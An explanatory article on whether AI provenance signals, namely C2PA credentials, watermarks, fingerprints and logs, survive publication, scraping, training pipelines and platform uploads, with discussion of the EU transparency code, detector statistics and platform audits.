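# Whether provenance signals survive AI data pipelines and model outputs

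## The signals, the pipeline and how survival is measured

A provenance signal is any machine-readable evidence of where a piece of content or an AI model came from. Digital photographs have long carried such signals in fields for the camera, the date and the photographer. AI companies now attach newer kinds to the images, audio and text that their models produce. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had by then signed a voluntary code of practice on the subject.

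Provenance signals usually serve a viewer who finds a picture online and wants to know what made it. But published content is also used as training data. An AI data pipeline carries it from the web to a trained model, and each step can damage or discard the evidence of its origin. Four groups care how much of that evidence survives. Providers want to know whether somebody has trained a competing model on their outputs. Dataset builders want to find synthetic data, meaning content that an AI model made, before it enters a training set. Auditors check what companies claim about their systems, and regulators have written rules that require content to be marked, which achieve little if nobody can read the marks later.

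### Three families of signal

The families differ in where the evidence is stored. Embedded metadata is stored in the file, beside the content. It includes the EXIF fields that a camera writes and the IPTC fields that a picture agency fills in, and anyone with an editing tool can change it. A Content Credential is a more secure form of metadata. It records the file's origin and edits in the open format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its cryptographic signature becomes invalid if someone alters the record. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, warn that a valid signature does not prove the content true. How much a reader can trust the record depends on how much they trust whoever signed it.

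A watermark is a pattern embedded in the content itself, in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. A secret key determines the pattern, and a detector with the matching key identifies it.

The remaining family of signals leaves nothing in the file. One example is a content fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the content and stays much the same after minor edits. It is stored in a database and compared with content found later. A provider's logs also belong to this family. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that such logs can connect a request to an account and record which model version answered it.

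When someone makes a picture of a harbour with ChatGPT, OpenAI says it puts a Content Credential in the file and SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, in the pixels. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company uses both because the credential holds more detail, while the watermark may survive a screenshot that removes the credential. If a photo agency then fingerprints the picture, all three families of signal cover it.

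These layers are independent and can contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) gave 500 watermarked AI images valid credentials that mentioned only a human edit. Signing doesn't change pixels, so every image had both a watermark identifying it as synthetic and a valid signature on a misleading history.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced that text from future models would carry a watermark. When a model describing the weather could equally well write "grey" or "overcast", an example from iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026), the watermark key makes one of them slightly more likely. A single "overcast" proves nothing, but over a long passage a detector with the same key can count how often the favoured words appear and compare the count with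 chance. OpenAI uses its own scheme, textGrain, for ChatGPT text in the EU.

The paragraph is worse protected than the picture. Pasted text has no file to hold a credential; C2PA covers text only inside formats such as PDF and Office documents, as Young and colleagues point out. Apart from the provider's logs, the watermark is usually all there is, and it needs room to work. Code, short factual answers and verbatim quotations offer the model few alternative words. The EU code of practice therefore requires no watermark in code snippets or in outputs shorter than 200 tokens, according to OpenAI. (A token is the unit a language model reads and writes, a word or part of one.)

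Detecting any of these signals is more informative than failing to detect it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA record as evidence "when present and silent when absent", and the same holds for a watermark. Content with no detectable mark may predate the marking scheme, come from a model that doesn't use one, or have lost its mark later.

### From publication to a new model

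Real pipelines skip steps, reorder them and put the same material through more than once. A typical route for the harbour picture and the weather paragraph is as follows.

The provider attaches its signals when it generates the content. People then publish the content, taking screenshots, converting files and uploading them to platforms. Data stored beside the content is most at risk at this stage, because each of these actions can produce a new file without that data.

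In the next stage, scraping, a crawler saves whatever a website serves, which may be a resized copy of the picture. This again puts the data beside the content at risk, and a record held elsewhere becomes harder to match if the crawler does not keep the web address. During extraction, software pulls the article text out of a web page or PDF and discards everything around it. Credentials and any other data stored around the text may be lost, but the wording of the weather paragraph does not change.

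Filtering removes whole items for reasons such as poor quality, the wrong language or small size. All three families of signals lose the evidence in discarded items, but filtering doesn't weaken marks in the items it keeps. It also changes the proportion of marked items, which matters to anyone who later measures the collection as a whole. Deduplication then keeps one of several near-identical copies. This again puts the data beside the content at risk, since the remaining copy may have already lost its credential.

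Dataset builders may have a language model paraphrase, summarise or translate their text, which can damage a watermark in the text because the watermark consists of word choices. A fingerprint of the old wording may stop matching too. Rewriting can also add a watermark. According to Nemecek and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that human-written text carries Claude's watermark after Claude has edited it, so a rewritten human article could enter a training set with an intact AI watermark.

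Encoding turns the material into numbers. It splits text into tokens, which software can normally turn back into the same words. It often shrinks images to a fixed size and sometimes compresses them with a neural network, which may damage marks inside the pixels.

Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly with each batch. The model does not keep documents or pictures as separate items, so metadata attached to the content and marks embedded in it can no longer be read from individual items. Training does not affect any list of sources the developer kept. Some watermarks leave a statistical trace in the trained model, a property called radioactivity. The new model's outputs may carry that trace, though later training can weaken it, along with any new marks the new provider adds. When someone publishes those outputs, the process starts again.

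### Reading a detector's score

A watermark detector gives each item a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked items it flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of marked items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A true-positive rate alone means little, since a detector that flags everything achieves 100%. Researchers therefore fix the false-positive rate first, for example at 1% or one in a million, and report the true-positive rate at the threshold that gives that false-positive rate.

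Many detectors convert the score into a p-value, which is the probability of a score at least this high if no mark were present. If the p-values are right, flagging everything at or below 0.01 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. The chance that an item is unmarked also depends on how common marked items are, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that this chance is 1%.

Some watermarks carry a message, such as an identifier 32 or 100 bits long. For these, researchers often report bit accuracy, the share of message bits that the detector recovers correctly. Chance is 50%, because the usual assumption, which *OSI* (2026) and *GaussMarker* (2025) both adopt, is that bits read from an unmarked image behave like fair coin flips. On that assumption the probability that at least k of n bits match by luck is

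P = [C(n,k) + C(n,k+1) + … + C(n,n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. The benchmark *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) sets k to the smallest value that keeps P at or below one in a million. For a 32-bit message that works out at 30 matching bits, or 94%. For a 100-bit message it is only 74. A bit accuracy of 80% is thus a failed detection for the short message and a very secure one for the long message, so bit accuracies for marks of different lengths do not compare directly.

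*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that advertised false-positive rates are less reliable than the formulas suggest. Many guarantees hold only on average over all the keys a provider might have drawn, but a provider draws one key and uses it on everything. If 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average rate is 1%, but a provider with an unlucky key has a rate of 10%. Setting the threshold from a sample of unmarked content avoids this problem, but the sample has to resemble the content the detector is later used on. When the researchers moved a SynthID-type detector to Python code, every key exceeded the intended rate.

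Establishing a low false-alarm rate by counting requires a large sample. According to the soft-binding benchmark, a tester needs 3,688 independent unmarked items with no false alarms before the upper bound on the rate falls below one in a thousand.

### Fresh output and what happens to it

Many watermark papers report detection on content straight from the model. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, call such a figure an upper bound on practical detectability. Jia and colleagues define the durability of a signal as the probability that a verifier can still read it after processing, given that the verifier could read it before, with the processing drawn from the route that files actually take. Multiplying durability by the true-positive rate on fresh output gives approximately the detection rate at the end of that route. For example, a hypothetical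 fresh rate of 80% and a durability of 0.5 give 40%. Even a durability of 1 gives no more than the fresh rate of 80%, because processing does not usually restore a mark that was too weak to read at the start.

It is also unsafe to combine durability figures for single steps. Phan and colleagues observe that most robustness tests apply one transformation at a time, while a pipeline applies several in a row. A paraphrase may leave a mark just above the detection threshold, so that a light edit that would have been harmless on the original text pushes it below.

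Survival also depends on whether someone is trying to remove the signal. Platforms recompress uploads and dataset builders resize images without aiming to remove a watermark. An attacker can study the scheme, try many edits and, where a public detector exists, query it until the result changes. Young and colleagues assess these cases separately and rate watermarks as resistant to removal by platforms but not to removal attacks. Signed credentials are hard to forge, but a screenshot loses them even when the person taking it doesn't intend to remove them.

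For training data I would expect accidents to account for most of the loss, simply because the processing is routine and covers everything.

A developer who trains on a rival's outputs in breach of the rival's terms has good reason to attack the mark. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) explains that, in most current schemes, anyone who holds the detector's key can also forge the mark on text that the model never wrote.

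### One item or a whole collection

Item-level detection tests whether a single document or image carries a mark. This is difficult when marked items are rare. Phan and colleagues give the example of a million documents, 0.1% of them marked, and a detector with a 90% true-positive rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The detector flags 900 marked documents and 999 unmarked ones, so more than half of the flags are wrong.

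Collection-level detection combines weak evidence from many items to reach a conclusion about the whole set. Susser and colleagues compare it to testing wastewater, which shows how widespread a disease is in a town without diagnosing anybody. Averaging many scores can make a weak signal detectable. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 documents carry a mark, and that the mark raises a document's score by two standard deviations, too little to establish that any one document is marked. The average over the whole collection rises by only 0.02 standard deviations. But the average of 100,000 independent scores has a standard error of about 0.003, so the rise is more than six standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance.

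The same arithmetic also magnifies errors. If unmarked text of that kind scores 0.02 standard deviations too high with the key in use, an entirely human-written corpus produces the same positive result, and a larger sample only makes that result look more certain. Duplicates also distort the result because they count the same evidence several times. A dataset builder cannot tell from a positive result for the whole collection which documents to remove.

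### Two questions about lineage

Model lineage, meaning which earlier models a model descends from, covers two questions. One is whether a model's weights were copied from another model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it a little further and release it under a new name. The new model's weights are then an altered version of the original's, and an investigator can look for the resemblance in the weights or in behaviour inherited with them.

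The other question is whether a model learned from another's outputs. In distillation, a developer collects a teacher model's answers and trains a student on them. The student can have a different architecture and share no parameters with the teacher, so comparing weights may show nothing, and any evidence has to pass through the text and the pipeline described above. A developer can also start from one company's open weights and train on another company's outputs, so ruling out one source doesn't rule out the other. Finding marked documents in a training set also doesn't establish how much they shaped the model. Jia and colleagues treat inclusion in a dataset and influence on a model as different claims that need different evidence.

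The companies that hold the detection keys largely decide who can check for a signal. Anyone can upload an image, an audio file or a PDF to OpenAI's verification page, but the company opens its text detector only to approved applicants, such as research and academic institutions. Anthropic has promised a public detection interface for Claude's text. Nemecek and colleagues want such interfaces to return a confidence score instead of a yes or no, so that outsiders can test how well the watermark withstands editing. Dataset builders would need the scores too, because collection-level detection combines weak evidence from many texts, and a yes or no for each text discards much of that evidence.

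## Choosing which marks to attach to AI output

A dataset builder can only look for marks that a provider attached. For each output, the provider can use one or more of the following: signed metadata, a watermark, a content fingerprint and a log entry. EU rules now push providers towards combining signed metadata with a watermark.

### The four options

| Mark | What it can record | Who can read it | Main cost to the provider | Common failure | Possible backup |
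|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Company, AI system, model version, time, list of edits | Anyone with C2PA software | Protecting the signing keys | A screenshot or upload creates a file without it | A watermark that leads to a stored copy |
| Watermark | Anything from a bare yes to a short identifier | Whoever has the key or access to a detector | Running a detector and keeping the key secret | Heavy editing, or too little content to mark | A fingerprint or a log |
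| Content fingerprint | Nothing itself, but the database entry can hold any detail | Whoever runs the database | The database, and people to check matches | Large edits, or two different pictures with the same code | Signed metadata, if the file still has it |
| Log | The output itself, the account, the model version | The provider | Storage and privacy safeguards | Deletion, or rewriting of the text | A watermark |

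Watermarks vary widely in how much information they can carry. An image watermark can carry an identifier that links to a full record stored elsewhere, but Claude's text watermark contains no identifier. According to Anthropic, a detector with the key can estimate only how likely it is that Claude took part in the writing. A positive result doesn't show which Claude model wrote the passage, which is a drawback for anyone tracing model lineage.

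Watermarking adds little to a provider's running costs, since Anthropic reports that it has a negligible effect on speed and uses no extra tokens. Anthropic also cites a Google DeepMind trial of answer quality on live traffic to the Gemini AI model, in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ by a statistically significant amount between watermarked and ordinary answers. 404 Media, a technology news site, objected that the people judging quality were data scientists or people who ask AI tools to write for them, and that people who care about writing might judge differently. The trial doesn't settle this objection, which concerns style and not how well the watermark works.

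Marks can also interfere with one another. Young and colleagues warn that detection errors increase when several tools watermark the same file over its life, as could plausibly happen to a picture that people keep editing with AI. They also note that a provider that later wants a better fingerprint function may be unable to convert its old database.

### Linking the marks together

Young and colleagues also examined, without testing any files, which combinations of marks would justify showing the public a confident verdict. They assumed that a provider had generated and signed a picture in a secure cloud service and given it a credential, a watermark and a fingerprint. They also assumed that databases linked the watermark and the fingerprint to a stored copy of the credential. They then listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might see after various attacks and errors.

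Only 20 of the 60 gave high confidence, and each of those fit one of two situations. Either the file still has its credential, or its watermark leads to the stored copy of the credential. In both situations, the cryptographic hash in the credential matches the file.

The hash is a hard binding, so it matches only the exact data that the provider signed. If a website strips the credential from the harbour picture but leaves the picture data alone, a checker can still use the watermark to reach a high-confidence result. If the website also resizes the picture, the hash no longer matches, even if the watermark is still readable. Websites and dataset builders routinely resize pictures, so few pictures in a finished training set are likely to give a high-confidence result.

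Young and colleagues set their standard for results that the public sees, and they would let forensic investigators see weaker results too. A dataset builder deciding whether to drop one picture among millions is closer to the investigator, because a wrong decision usually affects only one picture. Weaker results may therefore be useful to dataset builders as well.

The order of the checks is a bigger problem for dataset builders. In the study's flowchart, a checker who finds a valid credential in the file doesn't look for a watermark. A checker who trusted the signer would therefore accept the AI images described earlier, whose valid credentials mentioned only a human edit. Anyone searching for synthetic images should always check for both credentials and watermarks.

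Fingerprints did not provide a third way to reach high confidence. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of the study, recommends them for manual investigations and warns that they can be costly at scale.

### What the EU Code requires

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, and the final version appeared on 10 June 2026. Signing is one way to show compliance with Article 50 of the AI Act, which binds providers whether they sign or not. The marking duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the EU market (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Garina, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, 2026).

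The Act requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. The Code concludes that no single technique yet meets all four requirements, so signatories must mark pictures, audio, video, and text inside formats such as PDF with at least digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. A signatory may use one technique alone if it can prove to regulators that the technique performs at least as well. The Code names no metadata format, but IPTC, the news industry's standards body for metadata, concludes that only C2PA meets the criteria.

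Plain text needs only the watermark. The exemption for text under 200 tokens is provisional, and the drafters expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

The metadata only has to record whether AI generated or altered the content. The Code encourages signatories to add the names of the company and the AI system, along with the time, but merely permits them to add the model's version, which would be one of the most useful fields for tracing lineage.

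Fingerprints and logs are optional under the Code, and a signatory can't rely on them alone. The Code suggests logs for text and fingerprints for audio and images. Signatories that keep logs must let users control what is logged and how long the logs are kept. China's rules on "deep synthesis" are stricter. According to Young and colleagues, they require providers to mark AI-generated content and store log information, and they forbid anyone from deleting, altering or concealing the marks.

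Earlier drafts of the EU Code were stricter than the final text. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, one draft expected the makers of generative models to mark content themselves. The final Code only encourages them to build watermarking into the model, and leaves the obligation to mark content with whoever offers the finished system. According to Freshfields, the second draft also required a publicly readable watermark in audio, images and video, but the final Code makes this only one of several ways to meet a later requirement. That change was a loss for people who prepare training data, because they could have read such a watermark without asking any provider for access.

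Measure 1.2 deals with marks that content already carries. Suppose a user uploads a news agency's photograph to a chatbot and asks for a brighter sky. If the photograph has a credential in an open format, the signatory must preserve that credential as far as technically feasible, but may update the record to keep it accurate. Signatories must also forbid users to tamper with metadata marks, though for openly licensed models a note in the documentation is enough. The Code merely encourages signatories that run online platforms or search engines to preserve metadata.

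The duty applies to content that an AI system takes in and transforms into an output. It doesn't cover material a company collects for training, so a signatory can discard every credential in its scraped images without breaching this measure.

Reading marks from many providers is a separate difficulty, because a picture of unknown origin may carry any provider's watermark and a checker has to try one detector after another. Using more detectors also produces more false alarms in a large corpus. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked items, about 1% of human-made items will receive at least one flag. Signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a standard interface that routes each query to the right detector, run a shared detector, add a public "signpost" to the content that identifies the detector to use, or choose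 a comparable solution. A signpost would suit dataset builders best, since they could sort a corpus by provider before running any private detector.

Training corpora contain old material, so how long detectors last also matters. A signatory that retires a detector must replace it with one that can still detect earlier marks. If the signatory closes down without a replacement, it must hand the detector to the authorities.

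### How robust the marks have to be

The Code's robustness requirement looks demanding for text. Its list of ordinary processing that marks should withstand includes swapping words, inserting or deleting characters, paraphrasing, and "translation cycles" (translating a text into another language and back). For pictures, the list includes recompression, cropping, screenshots, and printing followed by scanning. Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks, such as attempts to remove a mark or copy it onto other content.

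The requirement is much weaker in practice because it applies only "to the extent technically feasible", and the Code sets no detection rate that a mark must reach after any of these operations. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test against their own benchmarks. Under the Code, all the marks on an item are assessed together, which helps with pictures but not with plain text, which usually has no second mark. The Code also acknowledges that text watermarks may be less reliable.

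Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, paraphrase and translation among the reasons text from Claude may have no detectable mark. Young and colleagues describe all text watermarking methods as vulnerable to paraphrasing attacks. A provider's signature on the Code is therefore weak evidence that its text watermark will survive when a dataset builder rewrites the text.

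The list of operations is open-ended, but none of those listed resembles training a model on the marked content, so a watermark can satisfy the Code even if it leaves no trace in a student model trained on that content.

### Marks in use by December 2026

Claude's text carries a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's text watermark. Files that Claude creates carry C2PA credentials where the format allows. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Barnes & Thornburg, a US law firm, notes that users can't switch the watermark off.

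Anthropic lists 19 models that watermark their text, from Claude Fable 5.2 back to Claude Opus 3. The watermark also appears when customers use supported models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Credentials are less widespread because Claude adds one only when it creates a file, and some cloud services don't offer that feature.

SynthID has a much longer record in pictures and sound. Google's *SynthID Detector*, which announced a checking portal in May 2025, reported over 10 billion marked items. By 19 May 2026, the total had passed 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. These figures count items when Google or a partner marks them. A picture stays in the total even if later processing makes its watermark unreadable, so the figures don't measure how much marked material a scraper would find.

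The partners matter because checkers need fewer detectors when companies share a scheme. PPC Land names OpenAI, the Korean internet company Kakao, the voice company ElevenLabs and Nvidia, which marks the output of its Cosmos models. OpenAI uses SynthID in its programming interface and its coding tool Codex as well as in ChatGPT, according to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters. In October 2026 Google announced a standalone platform for identifying content made with its own AI or its partners' tools (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). However, companies that use the same brand of text watermark don't necessarily share a key. Anthropic points out that its key can't identify text from another company's AI, even if that AI has a watermark too.

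### When a person's own work carries the mark

Soon after Anthropic announced its watermark, critics complained that it would also mark human writing. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) gave the example of a press release that a person drafts and Claude only cleans up, translates or formats.

Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, added a legal objection. The AI Act does not require marking when a system only assists with standard editing, and the Commission gives correcting grammar as its example. Stan attributes the problem to the design of model-level watermarks, which mark all of a model's output, whether it is a full draft or the user's own text with one comma corrected.

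Anthropic replies that the watermark depends on the words Claude chooses. When Claude proofreads a text, nearly all the words remain the writer's, and the corrections may be too few for a detector to find the watermark. This is a good answer for proofreading, and Stan's title overstates the risk to a lightly corrected email. The answer doesn't help with translation, where Claude chooses every word and the result carries a full watermark. Anthropic also accepts that a detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

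Whether it is an error to flag a Claude translation of a human article as AI output depends on why somebody is checking. A dataset builder who wants to limit the amount of model-chosen wording in a corpus would want to find the translation. A publisher trying to show that a person reported and wrote the article would find the flag misleading.

That reply doesn't apply to files. A file either carries a credential or doesn't, however little Claude changed, and Anthropic lists file conversion among the tasks that can leave a mark on someone else's work. Young and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this by using an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph, so that a detector reports it as AI-made. The full credential can expose the trick if it shows the original and the region that changed, but a dataset filter that relies on the watermark alone would discard the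 photograph as synthetic.

### AI output with no readable mark

Detection methods that depend on marks cannot identify unmarked AI output. If only 60% of the AI-written documents in a corpus had a watermark when they were published, even a perfect watermark detector would miss the other 40%. The estimated share of the corpus that carries a mark is therefore a lower bound on the share that is synthetic, provided that false positives and human work with AI edits don't inflate the estimate.

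Part of the gap comes from text that predates the watermarks. Anthropic has added watermarks to models it launched before August 2026, but it can't mark text that people had already copied from those models onto the web, and future scrapes will keep collecting that text.

Sampling settings create another gap. On some models, developers using Claude's API can adjust how it picks each token. Temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens, while top-p and top-k limit which tokens it can pick from. On six of the 19 models, including Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, text may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes any of these settings. That could matter for distillation, since someone collecting varied answers from a teacher model has an ordinary reason to raise the temperature.

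Code and short factual answers offer few alternative words, which limits the watermark under any settings, though Anthropic notes that comments inside code leave more freedom. A distillation set made mostly of code and short factual answers would therefore have a weaker watermark than a set of essays of the same length.

Providers that haven't signed the Code are harder to assess. Article 50 still applies to them if people in the EU use their output, as Garina explains, but they can demonstrate compliance in other ways. A dataset builder can't assume that these providers watermark their text, or that their detectors will connect to the signatories' system in 2027.

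Open-weight models may create the widest gap. A company that builds an EU product on downloaded weights must mark the product's output, but someone who runs the same weights privately to generate a dataset can skip a watermarking step that runs during generation. WITNESS (2026), a human-rights organisation, listed the requirements for open-weight models among four areas where the Code's second draft needed strengthening. The final text still only encourages model makers to watermark at the model level.

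California is trying to regulate these models through the sites that distribute them. According to Young and colleagues, writing in January 2026, the state's AI Transparency Act will prohibit hosting platforms from knowingly offering a generative AI system that doesn't put disclosures in its output, starting in January 2027. The disclosures must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", a standard the researchers consider technically impossible to meet.

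## Checking whether credentials and metadata reach the scraper

A Content Credential helps a dataset builder only if it is still in the file the crawler saves, and routine resizing can invalidate or remove it.

### What a manifest contains

"Manifest" is the technical name for a Content Credential. C2PA (2025), in a paper answering common questions about the standard, divides it into assertions, a claim and a signature. When ChatGPT makes the harbour picture, the signing software goes through roughly these steps:

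1. It writes the assertions, which are separate statements about the file. The standard defines 20 kinds, and signers can add their own. Two are compulsory. The actions assertion records what happened to the picture, in this case that software created it, together with a code for AI-generated media. The hard binding is a cryptographic hash of the file's data.
2. It collects the assertions in a claim, which contains a hash of each one. Anyone who changes an assertion afterwards breaks the match.
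3. It signs the claim with OpenAI's private key.
4. It adds an X.509 certificate, the kind that secure websites use, in which a certificate authority confirms who owns the key.
5. It can also ask an outside service for a trusted timestamp, as evidence that the signed file existed at that moment.

A manifest can't contain a hash of itself, so the software skips the part of the file that holds the manifest when it computes the hash. It may skip other parts too.

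If a newspaper later crops the picture in software that supports C2PA, the software adds a second manifest, which lists the original as an "ingredient". A user's prompt can also be an ingredient.

A checker tests the signature, compares the assertions with the hashes in the claim, and looks for the certificate authority on C2PA's trust list. It then hashes the file again and compares the result with the hard binding. A pass shows that a known signer issued this record for this file, but the record may still be false.

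### One picture through an upload

Suppose somebody posts the harbour picture to a website that shrinks every image and saves it as a new JPEG. The new version looks the same, but its data no longer matches the hard binding. What the crawler finds depends on how the website's software handles the manifest.

| What the crawler saves | How it happened | What a checker reports | What a dataset builder can infer |
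|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest intact | The website served the original file, or signed a new manifest after resizing | Valid, with the signer's name | The signed history belongs to this file |
| Manifest present, hash mismatched | The software changed the picture and copied the old manifest across | Good signature, altered data | The signer issued this record, possibly for another picture |
| Manifest gone | The software wrote a new file without it | No credential | Nothing about the picture's origin |

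IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) calls the mismatched case "modified" and gives re-encoding by a content delivery network as the typical cause. (Such a network keeps copies of a website's files close to its visitors.)

A dataset builder can still use a mismatched manifest. If it labels the picture as AI-generated, a server most likely resized an AI picture, since few people have a reason to attach an AI picture's manifest to something else. A mismatched manifest from a camera is much weaker evidence of the picture's origin, because anyone who wants to pass off an AI picture as a photograph has an obvious reason to attach one.

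When the manifest is gone, a checker can't tell whether the file ever had one. According to C2PA's own security document, the standard offers no protection against complete removal. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, warns that missing C2PA data can itself lower trust in content. Nearly every picture on the web lacks this data, so a dataset builder who trusted files less without it would penalise almost all of them.

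IPTC's Digital Source Type field is plain metadata that can hold the same AI code as a signed credential, but without a signature or hash. It remains readable after resizing if the software copies the field. A crawler should look for both signed credentials and plain metadata.

### What social platforms do

Most published evidence on platforms concerns labels that viewers see. For an audit released in October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only content made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with theirs.

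Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Results also depended on the device used to upload each item.

IPTC (2026) attributes many of the missing labels to platforms failing to read or interpret the metadata, so missing labels don't measure how often platforms strip it. LinkedIn labelled all the content from Google and OpenAI and none from Meta. Google and OpenAI put the AI code in a C2PA manifest, which LinkedIn reads. Meta puts it in the plain IPTC field, which LinkedIn apparently ignores. Pinterest checks both places but can't interpret Google's more complex manifests, so it labelled OpenAI's and Meta's content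 but not Google's.

LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67%, which is what a platform would score if it recognised content from two of the three companies and each company's tools supplied a third of the test items. Their results are therefore consistent with every signal arriving intact and the platforms failing to read some of them. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, raised another possibility with Indicator in October, which is that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

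A dataset builder can make Pinterest's mistake too. Google and OpenAI use different versions of the C2PA specification, so outdated software may miss manifests that are present in the crawled files.

Labels can also survive when credentials don't. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it had a credential naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the credential on the video or gave users access to it. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was "altered or synthetic", in a description that viewers had to open.

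The Post's test is the only one of these three that reports what happened to the data in the file; Indicator's figures are counts of labels. But the Post tested only one video, in October 2025, and its article doesn't explain how the reporters retrieved each platform's copy, so a different file type or download option might have given another result.

TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, which may improve its handling of credentials. But Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, already had seats on the committee when their platforms removed the Post's credential.

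Smaller networks have the same problem. In *More C2PA*, software developer Bray (2025) asked the developers of the Fediverse and of ATProto, the technology behind Bluesky, to stop stripping manifests from uploaded photos. He also wanted each network to add its own signed entry recording where a photo first appeared. The new entry could cover the resized file, so a crawler would get more than the original manifest.

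Dataset builders could run a small experiment to find out whether credentials from their own sources reach the scraper. They would sign files from several generators, confirm that the manifests are valid, and publish the files. Then they would fetch the files with the crawler that will collect the dataset, at the image sizes it normally saves, and run an up-to-date C2PA reader on every copy. Since every file started with a valid manifest, a missing one would show that publishing or crawling had removed it. It would also help to have the crawler save any AI label on the web page, since that may be the only disclosure left.

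### What California requires

A California law signed in October 2025 requires large online platforms to make "conspicuously available" any information that could indicate whether AI generated or altered a piece of content, according to The Washington Post. The EU Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata.

The Post describes a duty to show information to users and doesn't mention whether platforms must also leave that information in the file. This matters for training data because a platform could read a credential when a user uploads a picture, display a label beside it, and serve everyone a copy with the credential removed. A crawler that saved only the picture would then miss the credential, even though viewers could see the label.

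### What a crawler finds on news sites

IPTC's Metawatch project comes closer to showing what a scraper receives, because it fetches images from news websites and inspects the files. In its latest posted run, on 1 July 2026, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a manifest. Of those 15, 13 were valid, one had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate.

The count rose from four images in the 19 May run to 15 in mid-June, then stayed level. Their share of the sample rose from 0.09% to 0.22%, but with numbers this small a single publisher can noticeably change the total. Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website, and the other 11 from seven other sites, including the Astana Times in Kazakhstan and the Kathmandu Post in Nepal.

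OpenAI had signed six of the 15, so AI images do sometimes reach a news site, and then a crawler, with a readable manifest. IPTC doesn't publish how many of the unsigned images were AI-generated, so these six don't show how common AI-generated images are.

The crawl also cannot distinguish images whose manifests were removed from images that were never signed. A rate of 0.22% would result if publishers received almost no signed images and preserved every manifest, or if 22% of their images started out signed and the websites removed 99% of the manifests.

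There is evidence for both causes. Many images never had a manifest. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* cites a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which only 18% of AI image generators used C2PA-style labelling. According to C2PA's guidance for developers, many publishers, including the New York Times, also remove metadata from their images. Measuring how much each cause contributes would require comparing the published files with the ones the publishers received.

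For anyone building a dataset now, how many images carry manifests matters more than why the others lack them. A filter that relied on manifests alone would have found them in about two of every thousand images that Metawatch fetched.

### Getting a lost manifest back

A removed manifest may still exist elsewhere. In the simplest case, the publisher keeps it outside the file, which C2PA allows when the format can't hold a manifest or the manifest is too large. The manifest's address can be in the picture's XMP metadata or in a header, a line of information the web server sends along with the picture. A crawler that keeps only the picture loses the header. C2PA recommends that checkers look for external manifests but doesn't require it, partly because following the address can reveal to its owner who is checking.

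If no address remains, a soft binding may help. C2PA uses the term "Durable Content Credential" for a manifest that a checker can find again through a watermark or a fingerprint. For the resized harbour picture, the recovery works as follows:

1. Before publication, the provider puts an identifier in the picture's watermark and stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository.
2. The crawler's owner runs the right decoder on the saved picture and reads the identifier.
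3. A query to the repository returns the manifest that matches the identifier.
4. The checker compares the picture with a fingerprint inside the manifest, if the provider included one, in case someone has copied the watermark onto a different picture.

The recovered manifest still won't match the resized picture's hash, but it gives the signer's account of where the original came from.

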